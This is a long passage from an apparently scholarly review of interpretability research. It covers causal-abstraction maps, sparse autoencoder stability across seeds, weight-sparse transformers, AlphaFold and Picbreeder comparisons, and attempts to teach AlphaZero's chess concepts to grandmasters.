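Two controls in these experiments are useful more widely. One is to repeat a test on an untrained network. The flexible maps failed this control. Linear maps, which only take weighted sums, scored nearly perfectly only on the fully trained 410-million-weight model, and their score rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy. The other control is to test a map on new kinds of input. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the flexible map scored poorly. It had apparently learned about particular names instead of finding a step that the model applies to any name.

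Restricting researchers to linear maps would exclude the lookup table, and also the map that made Algorithm 2 fit. Sutter and colleagues hesitate to recommend this restriction as a general rule, because there is evidence that some networks store information in ways that no linear map can isolate. They call this a dilemma, since a researcher who allows only linear maps may miss a real step, while one who allows any map will find steps that are not there. They say their preference for linear maps here is an intuition with no formal justification.

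Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and try to solve the problem it raises by appealing to prediction. If we only want to control a network's output on a fixed set of inputs, a lookup table works as well as anything else. Usually, though, we want to know what it will do on new inputs. Suppose a child judges whether two faces have the same expression as a step in a larger task. If the step is a general judgement of sameness, the child should also manage with arrows that point up or down. A match that depends on a list of old cases gives no reason to expect this. Geiger and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues in which steps located with linear maps helped predict whether a model would handle altered versions of a task.

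### When linear maps mislead

Linear maps can also find steps that the network does not perform. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) explains how this happens, using a made-up grammar rule that no competent model of English follows. Under this rule, nouns for men take singular verbs and nouns for women take plural ones ("the woman next to the counter are").

Suppose that a layer holds two numbers. The first, g, is −1 for a man and 1 for a woman, and doesn't affect the verb. The second, n, makes the verb singular if it is negative and plural if it is positive. For "the man", both numbers are −1. We can linearly re-express the layer as g and v = n − g, which makes v equal to 0 for "the man". If we then copy g = 1 from a sentence about a woman and hold v at 0, n becomes v + g = 1, and the model gives the man a plural verb. Gender seems to affect the verb, but only because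 of the coordinates we chose.

The researchers proved that a linear map of this kind exists whenever one direction in the activations separates the inputs into two groups, another direction controls the output, and the groups are far enough apart. They then trained maps on real models, allowing only a rotation followed by a linear adjustment of two coordinates. In Pythia-1B, they found a map that made the false rule of grammar appear to hold.

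Their second case is more worrying because researchers had seriously proposed the step it tests, carrying a 1 when adding. Adding 27 and 64 requires a carry into the tens column, so replacing the carry signal with the one from 18 + 11, where nothing is carried, should change the answer from 91 to 81. A map trained on Llama-3.1-8B reliably produced such changes in some layers. But the model could add almost as well without the two directions the map had found. Deleting them lowered its accuracy on two-digit sums only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting two random directions left it at about 99.1%.

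This is good but not conclusive evidence against the carry, since later parts of a model can sometimes compensate for a deletion. By contrast, disabling the 28 neurons that Feucht and colleagues found in the same model made it fail on most sums. A claim about a step should pass both a swap and a deletion test, because the swap shows that certain activations can control an answer and the deletion tests whether the network depends on them.

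The danger of creating a false connection is greatest when a computer searches for whatever map makes the swaps succeed. Lindsey and colleagues had less opportunity to create one in the Dallas experiment because they fixed their labels in advance. But *Parasite Features* suggests that a sparse autoencoder could also combine two unrelated directions into one feature.

### Different seeds, different features

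A sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild a network's activations from a few features at a time, starting from random weights. If it uncovers the network's own features, different starting weights should give similar results. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its results were robust across two random seeds.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, got a different result with larger autoencoders. They trained two autoencoders, each with about 33,000 features, on the same layer of Pythia-160M, using the same text in the same order and changing only the random seed. They then paired each feature in one with a feature in the other, making the pairs as similar as possible overall. Each feature has one direction for detecting it and another for rebuilding the activations,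 and they counted a pair as shared only if both directions matched to within about 45 degrees. This is quite close in a space with hundreds of dimensions, where two random directions are nearly always almost at right angles.

Two autoencoders trained with different random seeds shared only 42% of their features. For autoencoders with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Among nine autoencoders trained on the Pythia model with different seeds, about 35% of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these features had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, while its closest match in another autoencoder responded to stray characters inside longer words.

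Autoencoders trained with a penalty on the total strength of their features agreed with each other more often than those that keep only a fixed number of the strongest features. Agreement fell as the number of features grew and rose with longer training. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a set of features is a useful way of dividing up the activations, not a list of what the model truly uses.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, looked more closely at the features that fail to reappear. They trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature from one run had about a 75% chance of closely matching one in another run, by a looser standard that compared only the directions used for rebuilding. But most features reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none.

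The unstable features mattered much less. The researchers removed stable features from the rebuilt activations in one test and four times as many unstable ones in another, because unstable features are active less often. Removing the stable features still did far more damage to the rebuilt activations and to GPT-2's next-word predictions. Unstable features also tended to respond to superficial things such as word fragments. Automatically written descriptions mentioned substrings for 39% of the unstable features and 11% of the stable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues report a similar contrast in other models and with other types of autoencoder.

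As a group, the unstable features were less arbitrary than they looked individually. In different runs, they lay in much the same region of the space of activations, but the autoencoders divided that region differently. For example, we can describe the plane of the circle of months with one axis from January to July and another from April to October, or with axes from February to August and from May to November. Two autoencoders might find the same circle, whose plane belongs to the network, but appear to disagree about every feature because the method led them to choose different axes.

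### Meaningful labels from an untrained network

Researchers often have a language model write the labels for features. To score a label, they test how well a model can use it to distinguish texts that activate the feature from texts that don't. Paulo and Belrose used 100 texts of each kind. A high score shows only that the label predicts when the feature is active.

According to a summary by Gerasimov and colleagues, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that autoencoders trained on transformers with random weights still produce features with plausible automatic explanations. This is possible because a random network turns the same word into similar numbers each time, so its activations still carry information about the text. An autoencoder can pick up the regularities of language from those activations even though the network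 has learned nothing.

Under Ayonrinde and Jaburi's three criteria, features found in an untrained network may meet the requirement of information but not of use, since the network performs no task. A label's score therefore means little unless it clearly beats the score from a random control. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies this standard by testing whether autoencoders beat random baselines at all. The control does not undermine the Texas and "spider" swaps, because their evidence was a predicted change in a correct answer, which an untrained model could not have given.

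### What the features leave out

Even a perfectly stable set of features would leave something unexplained, because an autoencoder does not rebuild the activations exactly. If x stands for the real activations, x̂ for the rebuilt ones and x̄ for the average activations, the share of variance explained is

1 − (average of |x − x̂|²) / (average of |x − x̄|²).

Joshua Engels and colleagues call the remainder, x − x̂, the "dark matter" of sparse autoencoders. Explaining a high share of the variance is only mildly reassuring, because variance is a poor guide to importance. In Anthropic's experiments with the Jacobian lens, the part of a probe that produced most of its effect accounted for only a small share of its variance. An autoencoder that explained 90% of the variance could therefore still miss something essential to a particular answer.

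Gerasimov and colleagues used a more informative test. They put the rebuilt activations back into the network and measured how much worse its predictions became. But this measure is an average too, and a small average decline could come from a complete failure on rare inputs.

Another approach is to divide up the weights instead of the activations. The aim is to write a layer's weight matrix as a sum of simpler matrices, only a few of which are needed for any given input. Because these parts must add up to the original matrix, none of the weights are left out. The parts are also used in the network's computation, whereas a feature of the activations only describes a result of it.

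Exactness does not make the division unique. Suppose that a layer doubles its first input and triples its second:

[2 0; 0 3] = [2 0; 0 0] + [0 0; 0 3] = [1 1; 1 1] + [1 −1; −1 2],

where a semicolon separates the rows. Both divisions are exact. If only the first input is active, the first division needs just one of its parts, while the second needs both, so a preference for few active parts selects the first. This preference does the same job as the penalty in a sparse autoencoder, and it also depends on which inputs tend to occur together. Dividing the weights therefore deals with the remainder better than with the problem of rival explanations, and researchers would still have to repeat the analysis with different seeds and test the parts by removing them.

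### Many explanations or none

None of this is evidence that networks are Type 2 systems, because a Type 2 system has no short explanation and these networks seem to have too many. Méloux and colleagues note that classical mechanics has two formulations, Lagrange's and Hamilton's, which posit different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. Having two formulations does not mean that mechanics has no theory.

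The length of an explanation, however, includes the map that connects the algorithm to the network. The algorithm for choosing between Juana and Kristi takes a sentence to state, but if it fits only with a lookup table that covers every possible input, the whole explanation is longer than the network. This is another reason to prefer linear maps and maps that work on new inputs, since a map that had to list its cases would be neither linear nor usable on new inputs. A perfect score with an unrestricted map is therefore no evidence that the network's steps have a compact description.

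The results do weaken the case for semantic explanation in one way. Some published features and circuits probably passed only because the test was permissive, and each one that fails a stricter test leaves less evidence that networks have describable parts. Losing this evidence would leave the question open rather than settle it in favour of the Type 2 view.

Redundancy gives the Type 2 view more direct support. When either of two pathways is enough to produce an answer, an accurate explanation has to include both, and each further pathway makes it longer. If a large model typically had hundreds of partly overlapping pathways to the same answer, each short explanation might be true of one pathway, but the full explanation might still be too long to read. The duplicate pathways in Llama-2 7B and the overlapping rules of thumb for arithmetic suggest that this happens to some extent. How much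 redundancy lengthens the full explanation depends on whether a common pattern generates the pathways, as the rule of Othello generates its 1,036 cases. We can't find that out by counting the explanations that pass a test.

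## Whether the complexity comes from the task or from the training

Spare pathways make a network harder to explain, but its task may not require them. If a task has no short solution, every network that performs it well will be complicated, however engineers train it. Training may also add complexity of its own, in which case another method might produce a network that does the same job and is easier to explain. A network's complexity could come from both sources. To distinguish them, researchers can study a task that seems inherently complicated, or compare networks that do the same thing after different kinds of training.

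### Marr's example

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does in the body. Marr suggested that predicting how a protein will fold might have only a Type 2 theory. Many influences act on the chain as it moves. At each moment only a few of the possible interactions matter, but those few are decisive. A simplified theory has to ignore some interactions, so it will fail if most interactions are crucial at some stage of the folding. The most promising studies of the time simulated the chain in detail, including the surrounding fluid and random jolts from heat, until it settled.

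A protein would take far too long to find its folded shape by trying every possible one. If a chain of 100 amino acids could bend in only three ways at each one, it would have 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, possible shapes, and checking ten trillion a second would take more than 10²⁷ years. Many proteins fold in under a second, so they evidently don't search at random. Biologists call this problem Levinthal's paradox, and the philosopher Eric Winsberg mentions it in *Cutting-edge science has moved beyond Occam's Razor*.

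A protein usually folds into a shape with about the lowest free energy its chain can reach. This description is short, but like "take the opponent's king" in chess, it gives only the goal.

### What AlphaFold solved

DeepMind's neural network AlphaFold 2 predicts the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory measurement. In *The Immortal Science of ML*, Andrews (2025) explains the trick that made the problem manageable. If, in a family of related proteins, the amino acid at position 80 tends to differ whenever the one at position 12 does, the two positions probably touch in the folded protein, despite being far apart on the chain. AlphaFold receives an alignment of many related sequences and the known shapes of a few similar proteins, and uses them to work out how each pair of amino acids is related.

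AlphaFold predicts a protein's final shape, but not the order in which parts of the chain come together, how long folding takes, or how it goes wrong. Marr's argument was about interactions that matter at some stage of folding, and a program that works from the evolutionary record can skip those stages. AlphaFold therefore neither confirms nor refutes his conjecture about the process. It does show that the final shape can be predicted by a method he had not considered, although nobody has turned that method into a Type 1 theory.

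Researchers who looked for something simpler inside such models have reached different conclusions. In 2022, James Roney and Sergey Ovchinnikov withheld the related sequences from AlphaFold and gave it candidate shapes, some nearly right and some badly wrong. Its confidence scores ranked the shapes accurately. They proposed that AlphaFold has learned an approximate energy function, a rule for scoring how physically plausible a shape is, and needs the related sequences mainly to find a good starting point.

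Other evidence suggests that AlphaFold relies on stored patterns. In 2024, Devlina Chakravarty, Lauren Porter and colleagues tested it on proteins that switch between two shapes. It captured the switch in only one of seven such proteins outside its training data, and its confidence scores did not separate low-energy shapes from high-energy ones. If AlphaFold has learned an energy function, the function seems to work poorly for these proteins.

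Protein language models learn to fill in missing amino acids and are never given protein shapes during training, yet researchers can recover from them which parts of a protein touch. Ovchinnikov and colleagues reported in 2024 that one such model, ESM-2, predicts these contacts largely by storing pairs of short sequence patterns that tend to occur together. Elana Simon and James Zou trained sparse autoencoders on the same model and found many features that match known biological categories, such as binding sites, but far fewer matches among single neurons. These matches don't yet show that the model uses the information.

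A catalogue of paired patterns would be like a telephone directory. A learned energy function would be closer to a theory of the problem, but so far it exists only as millions of weights that nobody has condensed into a formula. Neither finding shows how short an account of protein shapes could be.

### Whether science can do without simple theories

Winsberg draws a much broader lesson from AlphaFold, that scientific progress no longer requires simple theories. On this view, such theories may still help with some parts of reality, but we have no reason to expect them everywhere. Newton could predict a planet's orbit from a few equations because the details of its individual atoms average out at that scale. Protein folding has no such separation of scales, since individual atoms, hydrogen bonds, electrical effects and the surrounding fluid all matter at once. This is close to Marr's footnote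 about influences that do not act independently.

One reply is that AlphaFold owes a lot to theory. Andrews argues this against the general idea that machine learning lets scientists work without theory. Someone has to decide what the problem is, which data bear on it, and what counts as success. AlphaFold's alignments, for example, encode relationships of common descent. Andrews also cites the "no free lunch" theorems, by which no learning method beats any other on average across all conceivable worlds, weighted equally. A method that works in our world must therefore make assumptions that suit that world.

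This is right, but it only answers part of Winsberg's argument. A program can depend on a lot of biology without containing a simple theory of how sequence determines shape. Marr's warning about failed searches for a clean theory is a better reply. AlphaFold proves that people can predict shapes without a simple theory, which is a real discovery, but it doesn't prove that no such theory exists. A biologist who wants to know why a protein misfolds still needs an account of the folding process.

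### One picture from two networks

Protein folding can't show whether complexity comes from the task or from the training, because nobody knows the simplest way to do it. A cleaner comparison needs networks that compute the same function. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) used networks from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A small network drew each picture by computing the colour of every pixel from its position. Visitors saw 15 pictures at a time and chose the parents of the next generation, and an evolutionary algorithm altered the weights and wiring of the chosen networks. The website set no target, but one line of descent eventually produced a picture of a skull.

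Kumar and colleagues rearranged the skull network into ordinary layers without changing what it computes. They then gave the same layers new random weights and trained them by gradient descent to reproduce the skull. The two networks produced practically identical pictures. Because the input is only a position, one can also draw each neuron's activations as a picture and compare the inside of the networks by eye.

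In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists through the layers. Separate neurons correspond to the skull's overall shape, eyes, nose and mouth, and the network contains only 24 distinct patterns. In the trained network, the neurons form an irregular patchwork, and the symmetry appears only in the output. Changing a single weight in the evolved network can make the skull open its mouth or wink, while changing one in the trained network only distorts the picture.

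Kumar and colleagues call the evolved network's organisation "unified" and "factored", because it represents each regularity once and keeps independent regularities apart. They call the trained network's organisation "fractured" and "entangled". To check whether the trained network only looked disordered because they had chosen the wrong axes, they repeated the comparison with a standard change of axes and by shifting the weights in random directions, and the contrast remained. This makes that explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, since the multiplication networks that Nguyen studied also looked disordered until someone thought of the right relabelling.

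Kumar and colleagues suspect that the order of learning is responsible. Among the skull's ancestors, symmetry appeared long before anything like a skull, so later features could build on it. Gradient descent optimized for the finished picture from the start. They don't think gradient descent itself is the cause, and they expect that evolution towards a fixed target would often produce a similar tangle.

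The experiment shows that producing the picture did not require a tangled network. But the example was favourable, because the skull originally came from an orderly network, so an orderly solution was certain to exist. For photographs and ordinary text, one may not exist.

The evidence from language models is more limited. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but each time it added 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it answered 10 instead of 9. It apparently did not use one general method of adding. GPT-4 no longer makes this mistake, but Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that we can't tell from its answers alone whether it has a single method or just more special cases.

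### Whether gradient descent can do better

If the two kinds of organisation differed only in how they look, the difference might not matter much. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested whether it affects further learning. They built a network by hand to compute the absolute value of x as

|x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x).

A later weight k can multiply this sum, so changing k alters the slope on both sides of zero. Lehman and Stanley retrained the network on positive numbers only, lowering the slope from 1 to 0.25 and then raising it back to 1. After 20 rounds, the hand-built network was still far more accurate on negative numbers than networks that had learned the function by gradient descent.

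The advantage depended on changing the slope in small steps. A large jump could damage the symmetry, for instance by altering only the part that handles positive numbers. The advantage also disappeared when the new target was a sawtooth curve without that symmetry.

Evolved picture networks, including the skull, also resisted forgetting. But the more spare neurons Lehman and Stanley added to them, the more they forgot. Lehman and Stanley think retraining turns the spare neurons into new features that don't follow the existing organisation. This may be a problem for large networks, which usually have plenty of spare capacity. It also fits Méloux and colleagues' finding that wider networks allow many more rival explanations.

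Other researchers tried to get a similar organisation from gradient descent. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, trained a second network alongside the main one. It tries to squeeze the main network's activations through a bottleneck of a few numbers and then rebuild them. The main network minimises

total loss = task loss + λ × rebuilding error,

so it does better if its activations follow patterns that are easy to compress. When Sheppard and colleagues trained networks this way to draw a butterfly from Picbreeder, the successful ones had visibly more regular and symmetrical neurons. The results varied with the random starting weights, and the networks drew the butterfly's body slightly less well.

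The method also sped up grokking. With only a penalty on large weights, a small transformer learning division modulo 97 typically needed 98,000 training steps to solve new problems. Adding the best version of the second network reduced that to 8,000. Part of the benefit may come from the bottleneck itself, since some second networks with fixed random weights also helped, cutting the time to 33,000 steps in one case. Sheppard and colleagues didn't measure how easily anyone could explain the transformer, and people may be unable to interpret activations even when another network can compress them.

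Wiring and depth also matter. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept part of the evolved networks' sparse wiring, gave the remaining weights new random values and retrained them. Gradient descent then recovered some of the symmetry, so the order of learning can't be the whole explanation.

Do and colleagues also started from dense networks and repeatedly removed neurons that closely duplicated others in the same layer, shrinking one network from 5,477 weights to 343. To score the result, they altered one weight at a time and used a vision model to check whether the picture still showed its subject, such as a skull. Their method scored above zero, while three standard ways of removing weights scored zero at the same network size. For each picture, scores peaked at a certain depth and fell in shallower and deeper networks. The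 score is a rough measure, because a weight that hardly affects the picture would also pass. The method had some success with pictures from outside Picbreeder, for which nobody knew an orderly solution in advance, but the results were weaker for scenes with varied backgrounds.

Ordinary training may already produce some of this order. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) proposes that, in worlds made of independent parts, a transformer can track each part in its own set of directions, at right angles to those for the other parts. For five independent dials with three positions each, a list of probabilities for every combination has 243 entries, but a network that tracks the dials separately needs only two numbers per dial, or ten in total. This is a narrower kind of order than Kumar and colleagues have in mind, since a network could track the dials separately and still have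 several redundant mechanisms for reading each one.

### Training with few connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried to make language models easier to explain by removing nearly all their connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained transformers on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with all the weights and reduced the number they kept over roughly the first half of training, until only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. A neuron with so few connections can't easily mix many concepts or spread one concept over many places.

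To measure the effect, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing some code. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they froze everything else at its average activation. The circuits in a sparse model had about a sixteenth as many connections as those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. Deleting only a circuit's few components severely damaged the model's performance on that task.

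One circuit determines whether quoted text closes with a single or a double quotation mark. An early neuron activates on either kind of opening mark. A second neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first signal to locate the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the text, where that signal selects the matching mark. The circuit has 12 components and 9 connections.

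Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and averages the signal over the text so far, and a high average indicates a list inside another list. Two opening brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but in 40 tokens they give only 0.05. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would treat a long nested list as a simple one, and it did. This successful prediction of an unfamiliar error is much better evidence that they understood the circuit than a plausible diagram would be. Dense models of similar ability made the same error, which suggests that they use a similar method.

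With the total number of weights held constant, making a model sparser made its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Increasing the total number of weights while keeping the same number of nonzero ones improved both. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues could not keep their circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, this was still difficult a year later. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao describes having to train a special model as a drawback the team accepted because training one makes the circuits so clean.

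A small circuit for each task doesn't mean that the whole model has a short description. The description must include the positions of the nonzero weights as well as their values. If a million out of a billion weights are nonzero, the positions alone take about 11 bits for each nonzero weight. Sparsity makes it much easier to isolate and understand one piece, but the full list of pieces can remain very long.

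### How much of the clarity is real

The search for the smallest circuit can itself create a misleading explanation. In *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained similar models on simple stories and largely confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits. Drori then invented a nonsense task in which the model should continue a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The search found a circuit of about 30 components that did this with more than 95% accuracy. The circuit for the sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", had about 10 components.

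Another test used sentences with two names, in which the correct pronoun, "him" or "her", refers to the first person. In the examples that guided the search, the two people were always of opposite sexes, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the pronoun to the first name or by choosing the one that did not match the second. Drori ran the search 100 times and kept the 77 circuits that performed well. Many failed completely when both people were of the same sex. The full model was right 81% of the time in such cases, so the method these circuits used could not account for its behaviour.

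Drori sees this as a flaw in the search rather than in sparse training, and notes that freezing the deleted components at their averages, as Gao and colleagues did, may give more faithful circuits than setting them to zero. But on Drori's models, that method needed around 100 components just to match a pronoun to a name. It is still unknown whether sparse models keep their full advantage under a stricter test.

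*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) avoids part of the problem by examining weights one at a time. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, a far larger fraction than in dense models. The explained share of all weights is larger still, but it counts the zeros, which need no explanation. Sparsity doesn't always help, though. Pruned image networks can have circuits with less than half as many connections, yet their neurons are no easier to interpret.

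Dense models may also be less tangled than the contrast suggests. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that, in the layers between attention steps, a language model's own neurons give descriptions as sparse as those from sparse autoencoders. Some of the apparent tangling may therefore come from the methods of analysis.

### The least a task requires

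For any level of performance on a task, some procedure that runs in reasonable time has the shortest description, and no training method can find a shorter one. A particular network's steps may take much longer to describe, and that excess comes from training and architecture. The evolved network shows that a quite short description is enough to produce the skull, so most of the trained network's disorder is excess. The quotation-mark circuit shows that a short description is also enough for one small part of predicting code.

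An orderly network can show that a task requires less complexity than people thought, but a disorderly one can't show that the task requires a lot. When sparse training stops giving clear circuits beyond a certain size, the reason may be that the training method is poor or that the harder tasks need more complicated procedures. Gao and colleagues see room to improve their method, but also accept that more capable models may work in ways that can't be described simply. Training equally capable models by several very different methods could help separate these explanations. If their circuits for a task all stopped shrinking at about the same size, the task would be the more likely cause of the remaining complexity. If each new method made the circuits smaller, much of the complexity would have come from training.

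Better training could at most shorten the procedure and remove duplicates. Even a perfectly unified network would still have to store its arbitrary facts.

A clear new network would not automatically explain the networks people already use. Gao and colleagues took a step towards explaining an existing dense model by training a sparse model together with maps, called bridges, that translate between the two models' activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close double-quoted text with a single quotation mark. But training adjusts the bridges to make the two models agree, so they need the same controls as any other flexible map.

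## Whether humans can grasp the concepts that networks use

A network with a few clean circuits would still be hard to explain if the circuits used concepts that no human has. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a match against the champion Lee Sedol. Its move 37 in the second game surprised Lee and the commentators, and AlphaGo went on to win. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim write in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) that people still don't understand the general idea behind the move.

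### Alien concepts

Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare the concepts that a machine uses with those that its human interpreter understands. If the interpreter understood all of the machine's concepts, they would recognise everything they found in the network. Otherwise, the machine has some concepts that people lack. People could learn some of these with effort and good explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the rest alien concepts, which matter to the network's computation but which no human could ever understand.

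Successfully teaching someone a concept proves that humans can grasp it, but a failed lesson is only weak evidence that they can't, because a better teacher or better examples might have worked. Marr saw the same difficulty with Type 1 theories, since failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that networks have few or no alien concepts that are vital to their behaviour. They call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, humans can understand everything important for an intelligence's behaviour, provided that its knowledge falls "within some explanatory complexity class". The weak form is limited to most of the important behaviour. They think interpretability research cannot succeed unless at least the weak form is true. The Explanatory View doesn't guarantee that it is, because a network could contain an explanation of its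 outputs in alien terms.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer no arguments for the principle and leave the complexity class for others to define. If the class contained only systems whose knowledge people can follow, the strong principle would be true by definition, and we would learn nothing from it about any actual network. A single important alien concept would refute the principle if the class contained every network that anyone could train. The weak principle also needs a way to measure "most". They mention the share of variance explained, but that is a poor guide to what matters in a network.

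### The argument from universality

The closest thing to an argument for the principle comes from the physicist David Deutsch, whose 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity* Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite. A universal computer can run any program that another computer can run, given enough time and memory. Deutsch holds that people are universal in a similar way, so anyone who can understand explanations at all can understand any explanation. On this view, an advanced AI might think faster and remember more than we do, but we could make up the difference with time, notebooks and computers.

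The comparison with computers shows less than this. With enough time and paper, a person could run a language model by hand. At one multiplication a second, producing a single token from a model with 8 billion weights would take about 250 years, and the person still wouldn't know why the model produced it. The philosopher John Searle made a similar point with the example of a man who follows a rulebook to answer questions in Chinese without understanding the language.

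Deutsch's conclusion therefore needs the further premise that people can always divide an explanation into pieces small enough to grasp and then combine them into larger units. Mathematicians do this when they prove a lemma once and then use it as a single step. This method works when the pieces are fairly independent. If a great many pieces matter at once, as in Marr's Type 2 theories, a notebook can store them, but the reader still has to see how they act together.

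When Deutsch appeared on the Dwarkesh Podcast, the interviewer doubted that people can easily expand their memory and speed without limit. The interviewer also asked whether everyone can explain what the cleverest people can, noting that over a fifth of Americans scored at the lowest level in a national literacy survey. Low scores don't show what people could learn under better conditions. But someone deciding whether to trust a network needs an explanation that actual people can master in the time available, and Deutsch's argument doesn't guarantee one.

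### Teaching AlphaZero's chess to grandmasters

Chess can be used to test whether people can learn a machine's concepts, because AlphaZero surpassed every human player without studying human games. Even so, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) reports many strong correspondences between its internal representations and human chess concepts. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for concepts that people did not already have.

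AlphaZero combines a network with a search through possible sequences of moves. The researchers picked positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger than the other, preferred different moves. For each position, they compared the sequence that the search chose with sequences that it rejected. They then looked for a direction v in the network's activations such that, at every step,

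v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻,

where z⁺ stands for the activations along the chosen sequence and z⁻ for those along a rejected one. (They reversed the inequality for plans that avoid something.) Among the directions that met this condition, they took the one whose entries had the smallest total size, which favours directions with few nonzero entries. Other positions that met the same condition served as puzzles for teaching the concept.

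Schut and colleagues then filtered the candidates in two ways:

- **Teachability.** They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in a concept's puzzles, trained it on some of the puzzles and tested it on others. To be useful, the puzzles had to teach it more than random positions from AlphaZero's games did. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
- **Novelty.** They recorded the network's activations for 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games. They kept a direction only if patterns from AlphaZero's games reproduced it more accurately than patterns from human games. This removed 27.1% of the remainder.

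Fewer than 2% of the candidates passed the filter, so we can't infer from the experiment what share of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn. Many of the rejected candidates may have been familiar ideas or quirks of a single position. But the filter would also have rejected any concept that a student could not learn from examples, and alien concepts may be of that kind.

Four grandmasters who hold or have held a world title took part. They first tried to solve puzzles for three or four concepts each, then studied AlphaZero's analysis of those puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

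| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, but the usual formula gives at least 0.3 based on their counts of rises and falls. The gain is probably still more than luck, but it is less certain than they suggest.

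It is harder to say what the players learned. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that studying AlphaZero's analysis may only have primed the players to look for strange moves, although they think players at this level do so anyway. The grandmasters, unlike the network students, had no comparison group that studied AlphaZero's play in unrelated positions, which would have helped to settle this. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, reports that players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose a different one, which may have lowered their final scores.

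In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, which drew a black pawn forward to attack it, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the protection of Black's king, and in one continuation this allowed White to sacrifice the queen for a lasting advantage. In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero prepared to sacrifice a pawn beside its own king. The grandmaster solved none of the first four puzzles for this concept and two of the last four.

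Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using tactical threats to improve the placement of one's pieces over the long term. They admit that their description may not fully capture it and that it isn't immediately clear what the puzzles have in common. If the grandmaster did learn the concept, they learned to apply something that nobody could properly put into words. The result is evidence against the view that humans can't grasp any of AlphaZero's unfamiliar concepts, but it doesn't yet provide a semantic explanation of AlphaZero, which would require stating what the direction stands for.

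### New words for machine concepts

If existing words fit a machine's concepts badly, people could coin new ones. Hewitt and colleagues recommend this partly because researchers who use a familiar label are more likely to assume that the machine's concept matches their own. Hewitt and colleagues also expect the gap between human and machine concepts to widen as machines surpass people.

They create a word by adding an entry to a language model's vocabulary and training only the list of numbers that represents it, leaving the model's weights unchanged. Each training example pairs a prompt containing the new word with a response to prefer and one to avoid. In one demonstration, they taught Google's Gemma model a word for variety. Without the new word, Gemma nearly always said 5 or 7 when asked to guess a hidden number from 1 to 9, so even 100 guesses gave it only about a 20% chance of finding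 the number. With the word in the prompt, its guesses varied much more and that chance rose sharply.

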